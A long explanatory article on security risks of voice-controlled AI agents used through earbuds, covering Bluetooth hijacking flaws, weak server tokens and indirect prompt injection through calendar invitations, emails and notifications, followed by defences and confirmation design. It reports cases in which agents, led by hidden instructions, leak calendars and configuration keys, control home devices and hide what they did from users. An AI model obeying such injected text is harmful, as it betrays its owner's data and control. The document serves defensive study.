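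Such a check mainly shows that the wearer is speaking, and the wearer may be a thief. Software can also check the shape of the wearer's ear canal, which differs between people. The earbud plays a short sound, records how the canal changes it and compares the result with the owner's.

The user doesn't have to do anything for either check, so the inconvenience comes from false rejects. A loose earbud changes both measurements, and chewing can disturb the vibrations. An accuracy figure is useful only if participants removed and reinserted the earbuds between enrolment and testing, preferably on different days, because using one fitting throughout makes the task too easy. For the ear-canal check, the impostors in the test also need to wear the owner's earbuds, as a thief would.

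Neither check helps if an attacker can replace the earbuds. The phone receives only a digital signal, so a device that poses as the earbuds could send any sound along with a false report that the wearer passed the check. Earbuds could sign each result with a cryptographic key, but this works only if an attacker can't read the key from the earbuds' memory.

### Earbuds that accept a stranger

A phone treats a pair of earbuds as trusted because its owner once paired them. Pairing creates a link key, a secret that both devices store and use to recognise each other when they reconnect. A correct key is evidence that the phone has reached the same earbuds as before, but it doesn't identify the person wearing them.

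Two devices with screens can show the same six-digit number during pairing, so that the user can check that no third device has come between them. Earbuds have no screen, so Google's Fast Pair service compares the numbers automatically. Under Fast Pair, a phone that belongs to the owner's Google account can reconnect with a stored account key. The earbuds should accept an unknown phone only in pairing mode, which the owner switches on, for example by holding a button.

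Many accessories don't enforce that rule. In *One Tap to Hijack Them All*, Duttagupta, Wyns and colleagues tested 25 Fast Pair accessories from 16 brands, each already connected to an Android device and not in pairing mode. Using a Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer, they paired with 17 of the accessories without any action by the owner. The 17 included nine of the 11 earbuds tested.

The team ran each successful attack five times from 14 metres away. The median time was 10 seconds, and the slowest accessory took 38.8 seconds on average. Moving closer made no difference. More expensive devices weren't always safer. Sony's WH-1000XM6 headphones were vulnerable, but the attack failed on HP's Poly VFree 60 earbuds, which cost less than half as much. The pairing also failed on Apple's Beats Solo Buds, but the researchers didn't test AirPods.

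The researchers named the attack WhisperPair and reported it to Google in August 2025. Google rated the flaw, CVE-2025-36911, as critical. When the researchers made it public in January 2026, ten companies had vulnerable products, including Sony, JBL and Google, according to Malwarebytes' *WhisperPair exposes Bluetooth earbuds and headphones to tracking and eavesdropping* (2026).

After a successful attack, the attacker could play sound through every hijacked pair of earbuds or headphones and use its microphone. Some accessories disconnected from the owner's phone, while others stayed connected to both the phone and the attacker's device. Four models also worked with Google's network for finding lost devices. If their owner had never paired them with an Android device, an attacker could register them to another Google account and track their location. In one trial, the victim's iPhone showed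 a warning only after about 48 hours.

WhisperPair lets an attacker's computer take the place of the owner's phone and control the earbuds, but not the phone or the agent on it. The attacker could still record spoken requests or play a false announcement that a message has been sent. Duttagupta and colleagues suggest that a voice in the victim's earbuds could persuade them to approve a login, but they did not test this on victims.

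Owners can fix the flaw only by updating the accessory's firmware, the software inside it. According to the researchers' website, WhisperPair, a factory reset removes existing pairings but leaves the flaw in place. iPhone users are vulnerable too, because owners can't turn off Fast Pair in the accessory. Google released a fix for its Pixel devices in January, but SecurityWeek's *WhisperPair Attack Leaves Millions of Audio Accessories Open to Hijacking* reported that updating an Android phone wasn't enough.

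The faulty accessories had passed both their makers' checks and Google's certification. Google told the researchers that it had since changed its tests to catch the mistake. Duttagupta and colleagues also propose including the pairing mode in the calculation of the encryption key, so that a stranger who tried to connect when the accessory was not in pairing mode would not get a working key. The change would require new firmware but no extra step from users.

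### A stranger who poses as the earbuds

Flaws in chips from Airoha, a large supplier to earbud makers, can expose the link key and so help an attacker reach the agent. The security firm ERNW described them in Insinuator's *Security Advisory* (2025). Many affected earbuds and headphones let any device within about 10 metres read and change their memory without pairing, through functions intended for the factory. ERNW listed 29 vulnerable products, including several of Sony's best-known models.

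An affected earbud's memory holds the names of the phones it has paired with and a link key for each. An attacker who has stolen a key can use a computer to impersonate the earbuds without further access to them, and the phone treats the computer as a trusted accessory.

ERNW researchers demonstrated this whole chain. They extracted a link key, impersonated the headphones and made the phone dial a number they chose. Under the right conditions, they could then use the call to listen to sounds near the phone.

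Insinuator's fuller account from December 2025, *Bluetooth Headphone Jacking*, explains that an attacker in this position can also start Siri or Google Assistant. Depending on the phone's settings, the assistant may then send a text or make a call. ERNW announced a conference demonstration in which it would take over a victim's WhatsApp and Amazon accounts.

ERNW demonstrated control over the phone's calling functions and described a way to reach its voice assistant. It did not show an agent completing a longer task, such as finding a document and emailing it to the attacker. The same method might work against an agent that accepts requests through the earbuds, but how much the agent would do depends on its other checks.

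An attacker whose device poses as the owner's earbuds avoids several of the defences against injected sound. The device starts the assistant with a signal, so the phone has no wake phrase to check for the owner's voice. The sound also arrives digitally, so the phone can't find traces of ultrasound or a second person talking over the owner. A voice check on the request itself could still stop the attacker, unless they have a good clone of the owner's voice.

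The attack requires considerable technical skill, and ERNW considers people such as journalists and diplomats more likely targets than ordinary users. It advises people at high risk to use wired headphones, which avoid Bluetooth attacks but restrict movement.

Airoha sent manufacturers a fix in June 2025, but each company had to turn it into an update for its own products. Some didn't know that a supplier had used an Airoha chip. By December, ERNW knew of updates from Jabra, Marshall and Beyerdynamic but could not find a complete list.

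An update prevents further theft but doesn't invalidate a key that someone has already copied. An owner worried about this can install the update, delete the pairing from the phone and pair the earbuds again. This creates a new key and takes a minute or two. ERNW also recommends deleting old pairings from the phone, because each one gives an attacker another key to steal.

Automatic pairing can also put link keys at risk. *Stealtooth* (2025) describes an attack that silently overwrites a link key and evaluates it on ten commercial headphones, earbuds and speakers. An extended version places the attacker between two devices and can change the data the devices send to each other. In principle, such an attacker could alter the owner's spoken request on its way from the earbuds to the phone.

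### What a phone allows while locked

Unlocking a phone requires a face, a fingerprint or a passcode, so it is usually better evidence of identity than a familiar voice or a known pair of earbuds. But voice access is most useful when the phone is in a bag or the owner's hands are full, and the phone is often locked at those times.

Siri also works on a locked iPhone. In *Secure your app*, a talk from Apple's 2026 developer conference, the company's engineers warn that someone holding the phone could use Siri to reach the actions an app offers. Developers can prevent this by changing the `authenticationPolicy` setting to `.requiresAuthentication`, which requires the owner to unlock the phone before the action can run.

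Apple provides templates, known as schemas, for common actions such as deleting photos or creating a timer. It sets a default policy for each schema based on how sensitive the action and its data are. Developers can make that policy stricter but can't weaken it. If they try, the app won't build, and Apple's tools display an error with the minimum policy.

For a custom action without a schema, the developer decides whether to require unlocking. A shop could create its own "repeat my last order" action and fail to require it. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* describes checks that depend on the risk in a particular situation, so the system may still ask the user to confirm. But confirmation doesn't authenticate the user, because someone who has picked up the owner's locked phone could answer yes.

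Current phones tend to restrict access to the owner's information more than they restrict calls and messages. ERNW found that Siri on a locked iPhone could send texts and make calls but did not give access to notes or the phone's location.

Google's Gemini has similar rules. According to a February 2025 version of Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, people could use Gemini for calls, text messages and control of most smart-home devices without unlocking the phone, but had to unlock it for personal content such as the calendar. The March 2026 version keeps the requirement for personal content.

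This is convenient for someone who needs to call home while cooking. It is less suitable for an agent that writes messages by itself, because a false message in the owner's name could cause more trouble than a stranger learning about the owner's dentist appointment. Android Authority reported that the setting for calls and messages was off by default when it appeared in a test version of Gemini.

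According to a May 2026 version of Google's instructions, people who turn on "Hey Google", Voice Match and the lock-screen setting can send messages by voice while the phone is locked. This restores some of what people could do by voice before Google ended voice unlocking. Turning off Voice Match also disables "Hey Google", so people who distrust voice matching can't keep the wake word without it.

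A lock check can't protect a phone that is already unlocked, so an attacker can play a hidden command while the owner is following a map, for example. Asking for a face or fingerprint again before a risky action would make such an attack harder, but the owner would have to stop and pick up the phone.

The lock also protects only actions that run on the phone. When Vinkenroye's shortcut sends a request to an agent on a server, the server has no information about whether the phone is locked. An app's authenticationPolicy has no effect when that agent deletes a file on the owner's computer, so the server needs its own way to authenticate requests.

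### One token for everything

The access token in Vinkenroye's shortcut is a string of characters that works like a password. If it matches the server's stored copy, the server passes the text to the agent with a note that the user is speaking. The server adds the same note if an attacker who has the token types the request on a computer in another country.

The script also has an unsafe default. If the owner doesn't set a token, it accepts "your-secret-token", the same placeholder that appears in the instructions for the shortcut. If the owner copies both unchanged, the system will work immediately, but any reader of the blog post who finds the server can use it too. The script would be safer if it refused to start without a token. Vinkenroye's separate instructions for OpenClaw do tell the owner to choose a secret.

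Cloudflare's tunnelling service gives the server a public address made of random words, which changes after a restart. This makes the server harder to find by chance, but an address isn't a secret. Vinkenroye recommends a permanent domain so that the shortcut keeps working after a restart.

A long random token would be practically impossible to guess. A token that someone made up is much weaker, especially because the script doesn't limit wrong attempts. At ten guesses a second, a program could try every word in a 100,000-word dictionary in less than three hours. The owner can use a long random token without any inconvenience, since the shortcut stores it.

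Even a strong token can leak. It is visible in the shortcut's settings, so anyone with brief access to the unlocked phone could copy it. A friend who is sent a copy of the shortcut might get the token too. The token never expires, and the server can't distinguish the friend's requests from the owner's.

An attacker who has the address and token can send requests to the agent and receive its answers as sound files, without the owner's voice, earbuds or phone. If the server connects to the owner's main OpenClaw agent, as in Vinkenroye's example, those requests can involve emails, files and other tools. If the agent asks for confirmation in its reply, the attacker receives the question and can answer yes.

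An attacker who has the token may also gain access to earlier conversations, because the server gives every request the same user name. They could ask what the owner discussed yesterday. They could also tell the agent that Anna has a new phone number, and the owner's next message to Anna might then go to the attacker.

### Limiting what a stolen token can do

A safer server would issue a different token to each device or shortcut. If the owner lost a phone, they could cancel its token without updating the other devices and shortcuts. Each token could also have an expiry date and its own conversation history. The owner would need to renew tokens occasionally, but everyday requests would take no longer.

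Separate tokens are most useful if they also have different permissions. A shortcut used on walks might let the agent read the calendar and add reminders but not delete files or send money. An OpenClaw owner can set up several agents and specify which tools each may use, according to freeCodeCamp's guide. Vinkenroye's settings select the main agent, but the owner could select one with fewer tools and would then have to make some requests another way.

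The owner can also put the server on a private network that only approved devices can join. A stranger who stole the token would then need access to the network as well. The shortcut would fail if the phone lost its connection to the network. The server should still require a token, because another device on the network could be infected or belong to someone else.

OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects incoming messages to the agent, needs similar protection. Without a token, it accepts any connection that reaches it. The freeCodeCamp guide recommends setting a token and accepting connections only from the same computer. The guide gives conflicting accounts of the default, describing the gateway as open to the whole local network in one place and limited to its own machine in another, so owners should check their own settings with OpenClaw's built-in security audit.

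But a local-only gateway can still be reached indirectly. In Vinkenroye's set-up, the voice server runs on the same computer as OpenClaw and passes requests to it through a local connection. The tunnel makes the voice server public, so an owner could follow the advice about the gateway and still leave the agent open to anyone with the shortcut's token.

The gateway has its own token, which Vinkenroye sensibly keeps on the server and out of the shortcut, but an attacker may be able to get the agent to reveal it. Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk sent an OpenClaw agent an email with a false sender and asked for its configuration file. According to freeCodeCamp, the agent replied with the whole file, including the gateway token and the keys to other services. This was a test, but a criminal could have tried to use the token to send the agent more requests. Even a random token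 is insecure if the agent can read it and send it to a stranger, so the owner should store it where the agent's tools can't access it.

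## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An OpenClaw agent sent its keys to a stranger because of an email it read, and the email's sender never had to pass a voice check. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes indirect prompt injection to a mismatch of authority, in which the sender of an email or invitation has no right to direct the agent but their text influences it anyway. Checks on voices, earbuds and locks don't help, because the agent's owner really does make the request that sets it to work. Defences against commands injected through sound don't help either, because these instructions arrive as text.

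People who only listen are especially exposed to hidden instructions. An agent reading out the day's appointments will usually skip descriptions, dial-in codes and guest lists, because few people want to hear them. An attacker can put instructions in the parts it skips.

### A question about Saturday

In January 2026, the security company Miggo published an attack on Google's Gemini that shows how this works. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini something like "Am I free on Saturday?" To answer, Gemini reads every event in the calendar, including the attacker's.

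Android Authority reported that in Miggo's test, Gemini then summarised the victim's meetings for one day and put the summary in the description of a new event it created, where the attacker could read it. Gemini told the victim only that the time was free. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the summary included private meetings, and the hidden instructions had also told Gemini to give this harmless reply. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

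Someone who typed the question would have received the same reply, but a person at a screen may have the calendar open and notice an event they didn't create. Someone who asks through earbuds on the way to work hears that Saturday is free and has no reason to look at the calendar.

### The 2025 study of malicious invitations

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. An attacker needed the victim's email address and an ordinary computer. They usually put the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, though emails and shared documents could also carry them.

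Google had tried to prevent this kind of attack by dividing the work. A main model planned each task and started separate agents for the calendar, the home and the phone's own functions. The calendar agent couldn't start the home agent, so an invitation couldn't open a window directly. However, the calendar agent passed its results, including the attacker's text, back to the main model. The text included an instruction to wait until the user said something like "thanks" before acting.

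The window therefore opened when the user thanked the assistant. By then the calendar request was over and the user had just spoken, so a rule against one agent starting another didn't apply. People often thank a voice assistant out of habit, and someone who does so while leaving the house won't see the window open.

The researchers opened windows, switched on a boiler and lights, and deleted a calendar event. They made a phone join a Zoom call and stream video of its user, and they estimated a phone's location from its internet address. In another attack, Gemini put the titles of six meetings into a web address and opened it, which sent the titles to that server. When a user asked Google Assistant about meetings in another demonstration, it read an abusive message aloud.

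Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios, but they describe no separate demonstration for three of them (phishing, a self-spreading worm and false information planted in Gemini's memory). They also give no success rates, so the study shows what was possible but not how reliably it worked. They rated ten of the scenarios as high risk or worse, largely because the attacker needed very little.

A malicious invitation can also work more than once. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that any later question about the calendar may retrieve it again. Users can reduce the risk by having Google add invitations either only from known senders or only after the user has responded. These settings do little against a colleague or a former partner, and Google warns that the known-sender setting may reveal to people that they aren't in the user's contacts.

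The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google listed new defences, including more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working.

### Attacks after Google's fix

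Yair, one of the three researchers, then tested the new defences on Gemini's voice assistant. He reports in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) that Gemini refused every attempt to use the old delayed trigger. He concluded from trial and error that Google now compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last output, so a "yes" could open the window only if Gemini had just asked about it.

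Yair bypassed this check by making the recorded conversation differ from the one the user understood. A driver would hear an ordinary question and say yes, while the record showed the driver agreeing to open a window. This again let him control home devices and start a Zoom call. He could also store a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. The memory is tied to the Google account, so a false entry carries over to the user's other devices.

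The attack's instructions arrived in a phone notification, so any app that can display a message could deliver them. Voice made the attack easier because the assistant opens the microphone whenever it asks a question and the user naturally answers.

Gemini could cause some of the harm without a tool call, by announcing an invented message and attributing it to a real contact. For instance, it could say that the user's manager had asked for documents in a particular folder. Confirmations before risky actions wouldn't prevent this, because the user, rather than Gemini, carries out the request. Someone driving can't easily check whether the message is real.

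Google told SafeBreach in November 2025 that better classifiers had stopped these attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside research. The attack worked only on Android, where users can turn off Gemini's access to notifications, but then Gemini can't read their messages aloud.

Two months after Google's confirmation, Miggo published its calendar attack, which bypassed Gemini's defences, according to *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026). The attack's instructions resembled requests that users make themselves. Classifiers may still stop most attacks, but they have trouble with text that is suspicious only because of who wrote it.

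### Changed details and changed actions

In its June 2026 developer session, Apple distinguished two effects of a successful injection. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a detail of an action the user wanted. For example, a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent instead opens a malicious web page with the email's text added to the URL.

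Data poisoning and action poisoning sound different to a listener. After data poisoning, "I've sent your message" is true, and the user would notice the problem only if the agent also named the recipient. In action poisoning, the agent does something the user never requested and may not mention it in its reply.

Action poisoning doesn't require text that looks like an attack. In an experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), an email asked a man's assistant to confirm that he would moderate a conference panel. The agent sent the confirmation in response to the seventh version of the email. That version supplied the wording of the reply and presented sending it as a routine job for an assistant, which might have worked on a human secretary too, even though the email didn't claim that the man had agreed to moderate.

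Even a timer can be risky. Apple's engineers give the example of an imaginary tea app that lets an agent set a brewing timer. An unwanted timer does little harm, but the model can give it a label, and an attacker's text could lead the model to store further instructions there. When the user later asks which timers are running, the agent reads the label and the instructions enter a new conversation, even if the original email or invitation is gone. For this reason, Apple doesn't exempt timers from its risk-based confirmations.

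*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tests the same principle with an agent's memory. A document contains an instruction to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain account to every new calendar event. The rule takes effect when the user later makes an innocent request. If the user asks the agent to schedule lunch with Anna on Friday, the agent can correctly say that it has booked the lunch, even though it has also invited a stranger.

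### Private data, untrusted content and outward actions

Apple's engineers also drew on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which holds that users are in most danger when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An outsider who wants to steal data needs the untrusted content to give the agent instructions, private data worth leaking, and a way for the agent to send it out. Apple broadened the last condition to include any action with side effects, since opening a window can cause harm without revealing anything.

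A calendar alone meets two of these conditions, because it contains the owner's private appointments and anyone who can send an invitation can add text to it. Email also meets both. An agent connected to a calendar, email and a chat service, as Plaud's agent and Claude's voice mode can be, may easily meet all three.

Looking something up on the web is an outward action because the address can contain private data, as Nassi and colleagues showed with the meeting titles. Creating a calendar event is also an outward action if someone else can see it. A user who allows an agent to "read the web and manage my calendar" may not realise that either permission lets the agent send data out.

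### How often hidden instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports results from a public competition. Participants tried to override an agent's rules openly, hide instructions in legitimate content, or pose as someone with authority. They made between 50,000 and 111,000 attempts with each strategy, and each worked 3.4% of the time.

An attack success rate of 3.4% gives limited protection when an attacker can easily send more invitations. Twenty independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.966²⁰), and changing the wording each time helps make the attempts independent. Some competitors also told the agent not to mention what it had done. One attack was disguised as the transcript of a voice memo attached to an email and asked the agent to open a garage door silently.

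RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, measured a much higher rate on the small language model that Apple builds into its devices. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes two techniques that the researchers combined. They used an automated search to find a string of apparent gibberish that made the model carry out any instruction placed inside it. They also disguised forbidden words so that Apple's filters for harmful text missed them but a screen displayed them normally.

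For each of 100 trials, the researchers randomly combined a task, an offensive sentence and an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph. They hid the attack in the paragraph and checked whether the model produced the sentence. It did in 76% of trials, though with a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 83%.

RSAC reported the problem to Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4, released in March 2026. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* says the researchers saw no sign of criminal use. Their estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million people had been using vulnerable apps is very rough, because they extrapolated it from the number of App Store reviews.

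The test involved no speech and no Siri requests. The attack counted as a success based on how the model's text would look on a screen. A speech synthesiser might have read the disguised words as nonsense, so the trick might not work on a listener. RSAC also suggested that an attacker could reach health data or family videos through apps that use the model, but the 100 trials didn't test whether the model would misuse an app's tools. The 76% success rate shows how easily hidden text could control what the model wrote before the update, but it is weak evidence of how often such text would make a voice agent send a message or open a door.

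### Marking untrusted text

Apple advises developers to start with deterministic defences, which are fixed rules that ordinary software applies regardless of the model's output. A probabilistic defence depends on the model responding as intended, so it only lowers the odds of a successful attack.

Marking untrusted text, or spotlighting, does not always work. The developer puts labels around a friend's post or a calendar entry so that the model treats it as information, not instructions, and users notice no difference. In Apple's framework, these labels last for only one pass through the model, so the app has to add them again after every tool call.

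*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of spotlighting that marks the trusted text instead of the untrusted text, which also relies on the model to respect the labels. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that kept rewriting its attacks in response to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks against this defence.

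The results differ because a fixed list contains attacks written before the defence existed, while a real attacker can study the finished product and practise on their own account, as Nassi and colleagues did. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so 95% is closer to a worst case than to the risk from an average malicious invitation. Marking is still worth using because it takes so little effort, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to protect a front door.

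Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, argues that nobody can block these attacks as a class without a fundamental advance in the science of language models. If he is right, the more promising approach is to limit what a successful attack can do.

### Removing private data

One way to do this is redaction, which removes private data before the model receives it. If software deletes a card number from an order history, no hidden instruction can get the model to reveal that number. Redaction protects only the data that the software finds. The software can reliably recognise card numbers by their format, but it may miss a sentence about someone's illness.

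Redaction also doesn't prevent harm that requires no private data, such as opening a window. And it works badly when the user wants to hear the private data. An agent can order tea without knowing the user's old addresses, but it can't read out today's appointments if the software has removed them. In Miggo's attack, the stolen meetings were part of the calendar Gemini had to search to answer the question.

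### Restricting tools after untrusted content

Tool restriction lets the agent read private data but limits what it can do next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The simplest way to enforce this is to disable the tools that can take such actions until the conversation ends. This would have stopped the calendar attacks that opened windows or started Zoom calls, including those that ran only after the owner said "thanks". But the owner could no longer say "read me my appointments" and then "tell Anna I'll be late" without starting a new conversation in between.

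A more flexible method tracks where information came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. If an agent combines two pieces, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so a summary that draws on a stranger's invitation and a private note is both untrusted and secret. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the condition for allowing a tool call:

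ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every detail i

Here ℓ is the label on the agent's choice of tool, and ℓᵢ is the label on each detail, such as the recipient or the text. The π values are the most restrictive labels that the policy accepts for each, and ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". The condition on ℓ addresses action poisoning, and the condition on ℓᵢ addresses data poisoning. Ordinary software makes the comparison, so clever wording can't change the rule.

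The table illustrates how such a policy would work for an agent that has just read a calendar containing a stranger's invitation. It doesn't describe an actual product.

| Next step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the appointments to the owner | Allowed | The owner may hear them, and nothing else changes |
| Open a window | Blocked | The invitation may have influenced the choice |
| Put a summary of private meetings in an event that a stranger can see | Blocked | The stranger may not read the meetings |
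| Set a timer with a label taken from the invitation | Allowed only if the label stays marked as untrusted | The agent may read it again later |

Blocking can stop a request that the owner really made. Developers can avoid some of these refusals by dividing the work between two models, an idea Willison also proposed. One model plans the task from the owner's words and never reads untrusted content. The other reads that content but can't call tools, and returns only a value.

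Suppose the owner says "tell Anna when my first meeting starts". The planning model chooses the message tool and Anna as the recipient, and the reading model supplies "10:30". An invitation can't redirect the message or open a window. But the guarantee covers only what the agent does with the information, so an invitation could still create a false 9 o'clock meeting, and Anna would receive the wrong time.

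This design is less useful when the next step depends on what the agent reads. The planning model can plan almost nothing from "Do what Anna's email asks" alone. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes letting users explicitly delegate such decisions, as when they ask an agent to follow a recipe, but only within the scope of that task. The recipe could then lead the agent to add ingredients to a shopping list but not to send an email.

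According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), such a guarantee also holds only where the software tracks the marks on data, which is rarely everywhere. If Apple's clock app saves a timer's label without recording that the words came from a stranger, the agent will later read them as the owner's own text. To prevent this, every app that keeps such text would have to store the untrusted mark with it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* sets a similar requirement for sensitive data, whose marks must persist from one session to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adds that agents constantly paraphrase and summarise, so the attacker's influence can survive even when none of the original words do.

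*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. An agent with a narrow job can offer stronger ones. Giving the earbuds a separate OpenClaw agent with fewer tools limits the damage from a stolen token. It also limits the damage from hidden instructions if that agent has no web access, no memory it can change and no tool that sends or alters anything. A malicious invitation could still make the agent say something false, but couldn't make it open a window or pass on the day's meetings.

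## Confirming an action without a screen

A confirmation can catch a mistake made at any earlier step, such as mishearing a surname or following an instruction hidden in an invitation, but only if the user hears enough to notice it. An earbud user has only a few seconds of speech to judge by and usually answers through the same microphone that picked up the request.

### When a question is worth asking

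Whether the agent should ask depends on the chance that the action is wrong (p), the loss if a wrong action goes ahead (L), the chance that the user catches the error when asked (d), and the cost of asking (c). An agent that never asks loses p × L per action on average. Asking reduces that loss by d × p × L but costs the user c every time, so it pays when:

d × p × L > c

Decision theorists refer to the benefit of asking as the "value of information." *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1956 and 1966.

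The cost c includes time, annoyance and the occasional correct action that the user refuses by mistake. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action on a screen spent about eight seconds on each decision and refused about 6% of the actions their task required. At £15 an hour, eight seconds are worth about 3p. The examples below set c at 10p to allow for the other costs and assume that one action in 20 is wrong. Both figures, and the losses in the examples, are illustrative.

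| Action | Loss if wrong | Average saving if the user catches 90% of errors | If the user catches 30% | If the user catches none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a timer | 20p | 0.9p | 0.3p | 0 |
| Send a message | £5 | 22.5p | 7.5p | 0 |
| Make a payment | £100 | £4.50 | £1.50 | 0 |

With an attentive user, the agent should set the timer without asking, but ask before sending the message or making the payment. If the user catches only 30% of errors, asking about the message does more harm than good, and if the user catches none, asking about any of the three actions has no benefit.

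The formula omits a third option, holding the payment until a better check is possible, so a low d doesn't justify sending the money without asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which weighs similar costs and benefits, adds that even a very large expected benefit can't make up for missing authorisation.

The agent also has to estimate p, which is easier for misunderstandings than for attacks. An unclear transcript is a good reason to ask, but a command from a hidden loudspeaker or a malicious invitation may be clear. The agent therefore needs to raise its estimate after reading something from a stranger, however confident it is about the request.

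In a task with many steps, it also matters when the agent asks for confirmation. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Checks at calculated points during the task reduced the average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The participants could see a screen and redo the work after an error. A voice agent can't take back an email it has sent, so it should ask before the first irreversible step at the latest.

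### Why people approve without checking

Frequent questions lower d because people start to approve out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who use AI agents in software development. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

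Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its requests, according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because someone who checked every request perfectly would also approve 93% if 93% were acceptable. An experiment can measure how well users catch bad actions only if it includes some that they ought to refuse.

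In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 60% of the time. Of 34 people, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only four refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Each question described the action in plain language, including the recipient or amount, so participants had the information they needed.

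The 60% figure may be too low for real mistakes, because no real money was involved and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. It may be too high for everyday use, because the session took about 11 minutes, which left little time for a habit to form.

Users are also poor judges of how well they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and they were often highly confident even when they missed them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Customers' feeling of control is therefore weak evidence that a product's confirmations work.

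Uninformative confirmation questions can lead people to stop answering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate customers. They tended to follow the agent's path and overlook the manipulation, but they almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked, for instance before placing an order. This is a reason for agents to ask only before important actions.

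Users can't skim a spoken question, but they can say "yes" before the agent reads out the amount of a payment. The agent could ignore any answer given before it has read out the important details, which would delay an impatient user by a few seconds.

### When an attacker can say yes

Habit lowers d gradually, but an attacker who can answer the confirmation question may reduce it almost to zero. An attacker with a stolen access token, or a computer that impersonates the owner's earbuds, can answer without the owner hearing anything.

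An attacker with a hidden loudspeaker can guess when the agent will ask for confirmation and play "yes" before the user answers. The user still hears the question and may object, so the agent can reduce this risk by waiting a few seconds before a risky action and letting a "no" override an earlier "yes", although the wait slows down every approval.

An attacker can exploit the user's own spoken confirmation if the user misunderstands the question. In SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, a driver's innocent "yes" opened a window. To prevent this, ordinary software should write the question from the tool call, without letting the language model rephrase it, and then run exactly that call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

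The paper also warns that a confirmation question may omit information the user needs to judge the action. "Share Friday's event with Tom?" sounds harmless unless the user knows that the agent has just copied a list of private meetings into the event. The agent would need to mention in its question that the event contains private information, which requires software that tracks where the text came from.

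### A bare yes or no

A spoken prompt such as "Shall I send it?" takes about a second, but it gives the user nothing to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that such prompts leave people essentially guessing.

Even when the user knows that the action is wrong, the speech recogniser can miss their "no". *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) analysed 449 conversations with RoomLine, a telephone system for booking meeting rooms. When RoomLine asked callers to confirm a detail it had got wrong, 72% of their replies contained a "no" or something similar, but only 61% of the recogniser's transcripts did. The recogniser rarely produced a "yes" in these cases (1%).

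Another system made the more dangerous mistake of taking a spoken refusal for acceptance. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* reports an experiment in which people planned routes with a computer. Seven attempts failed, four of them because recognition errors led the system to make this mistake.

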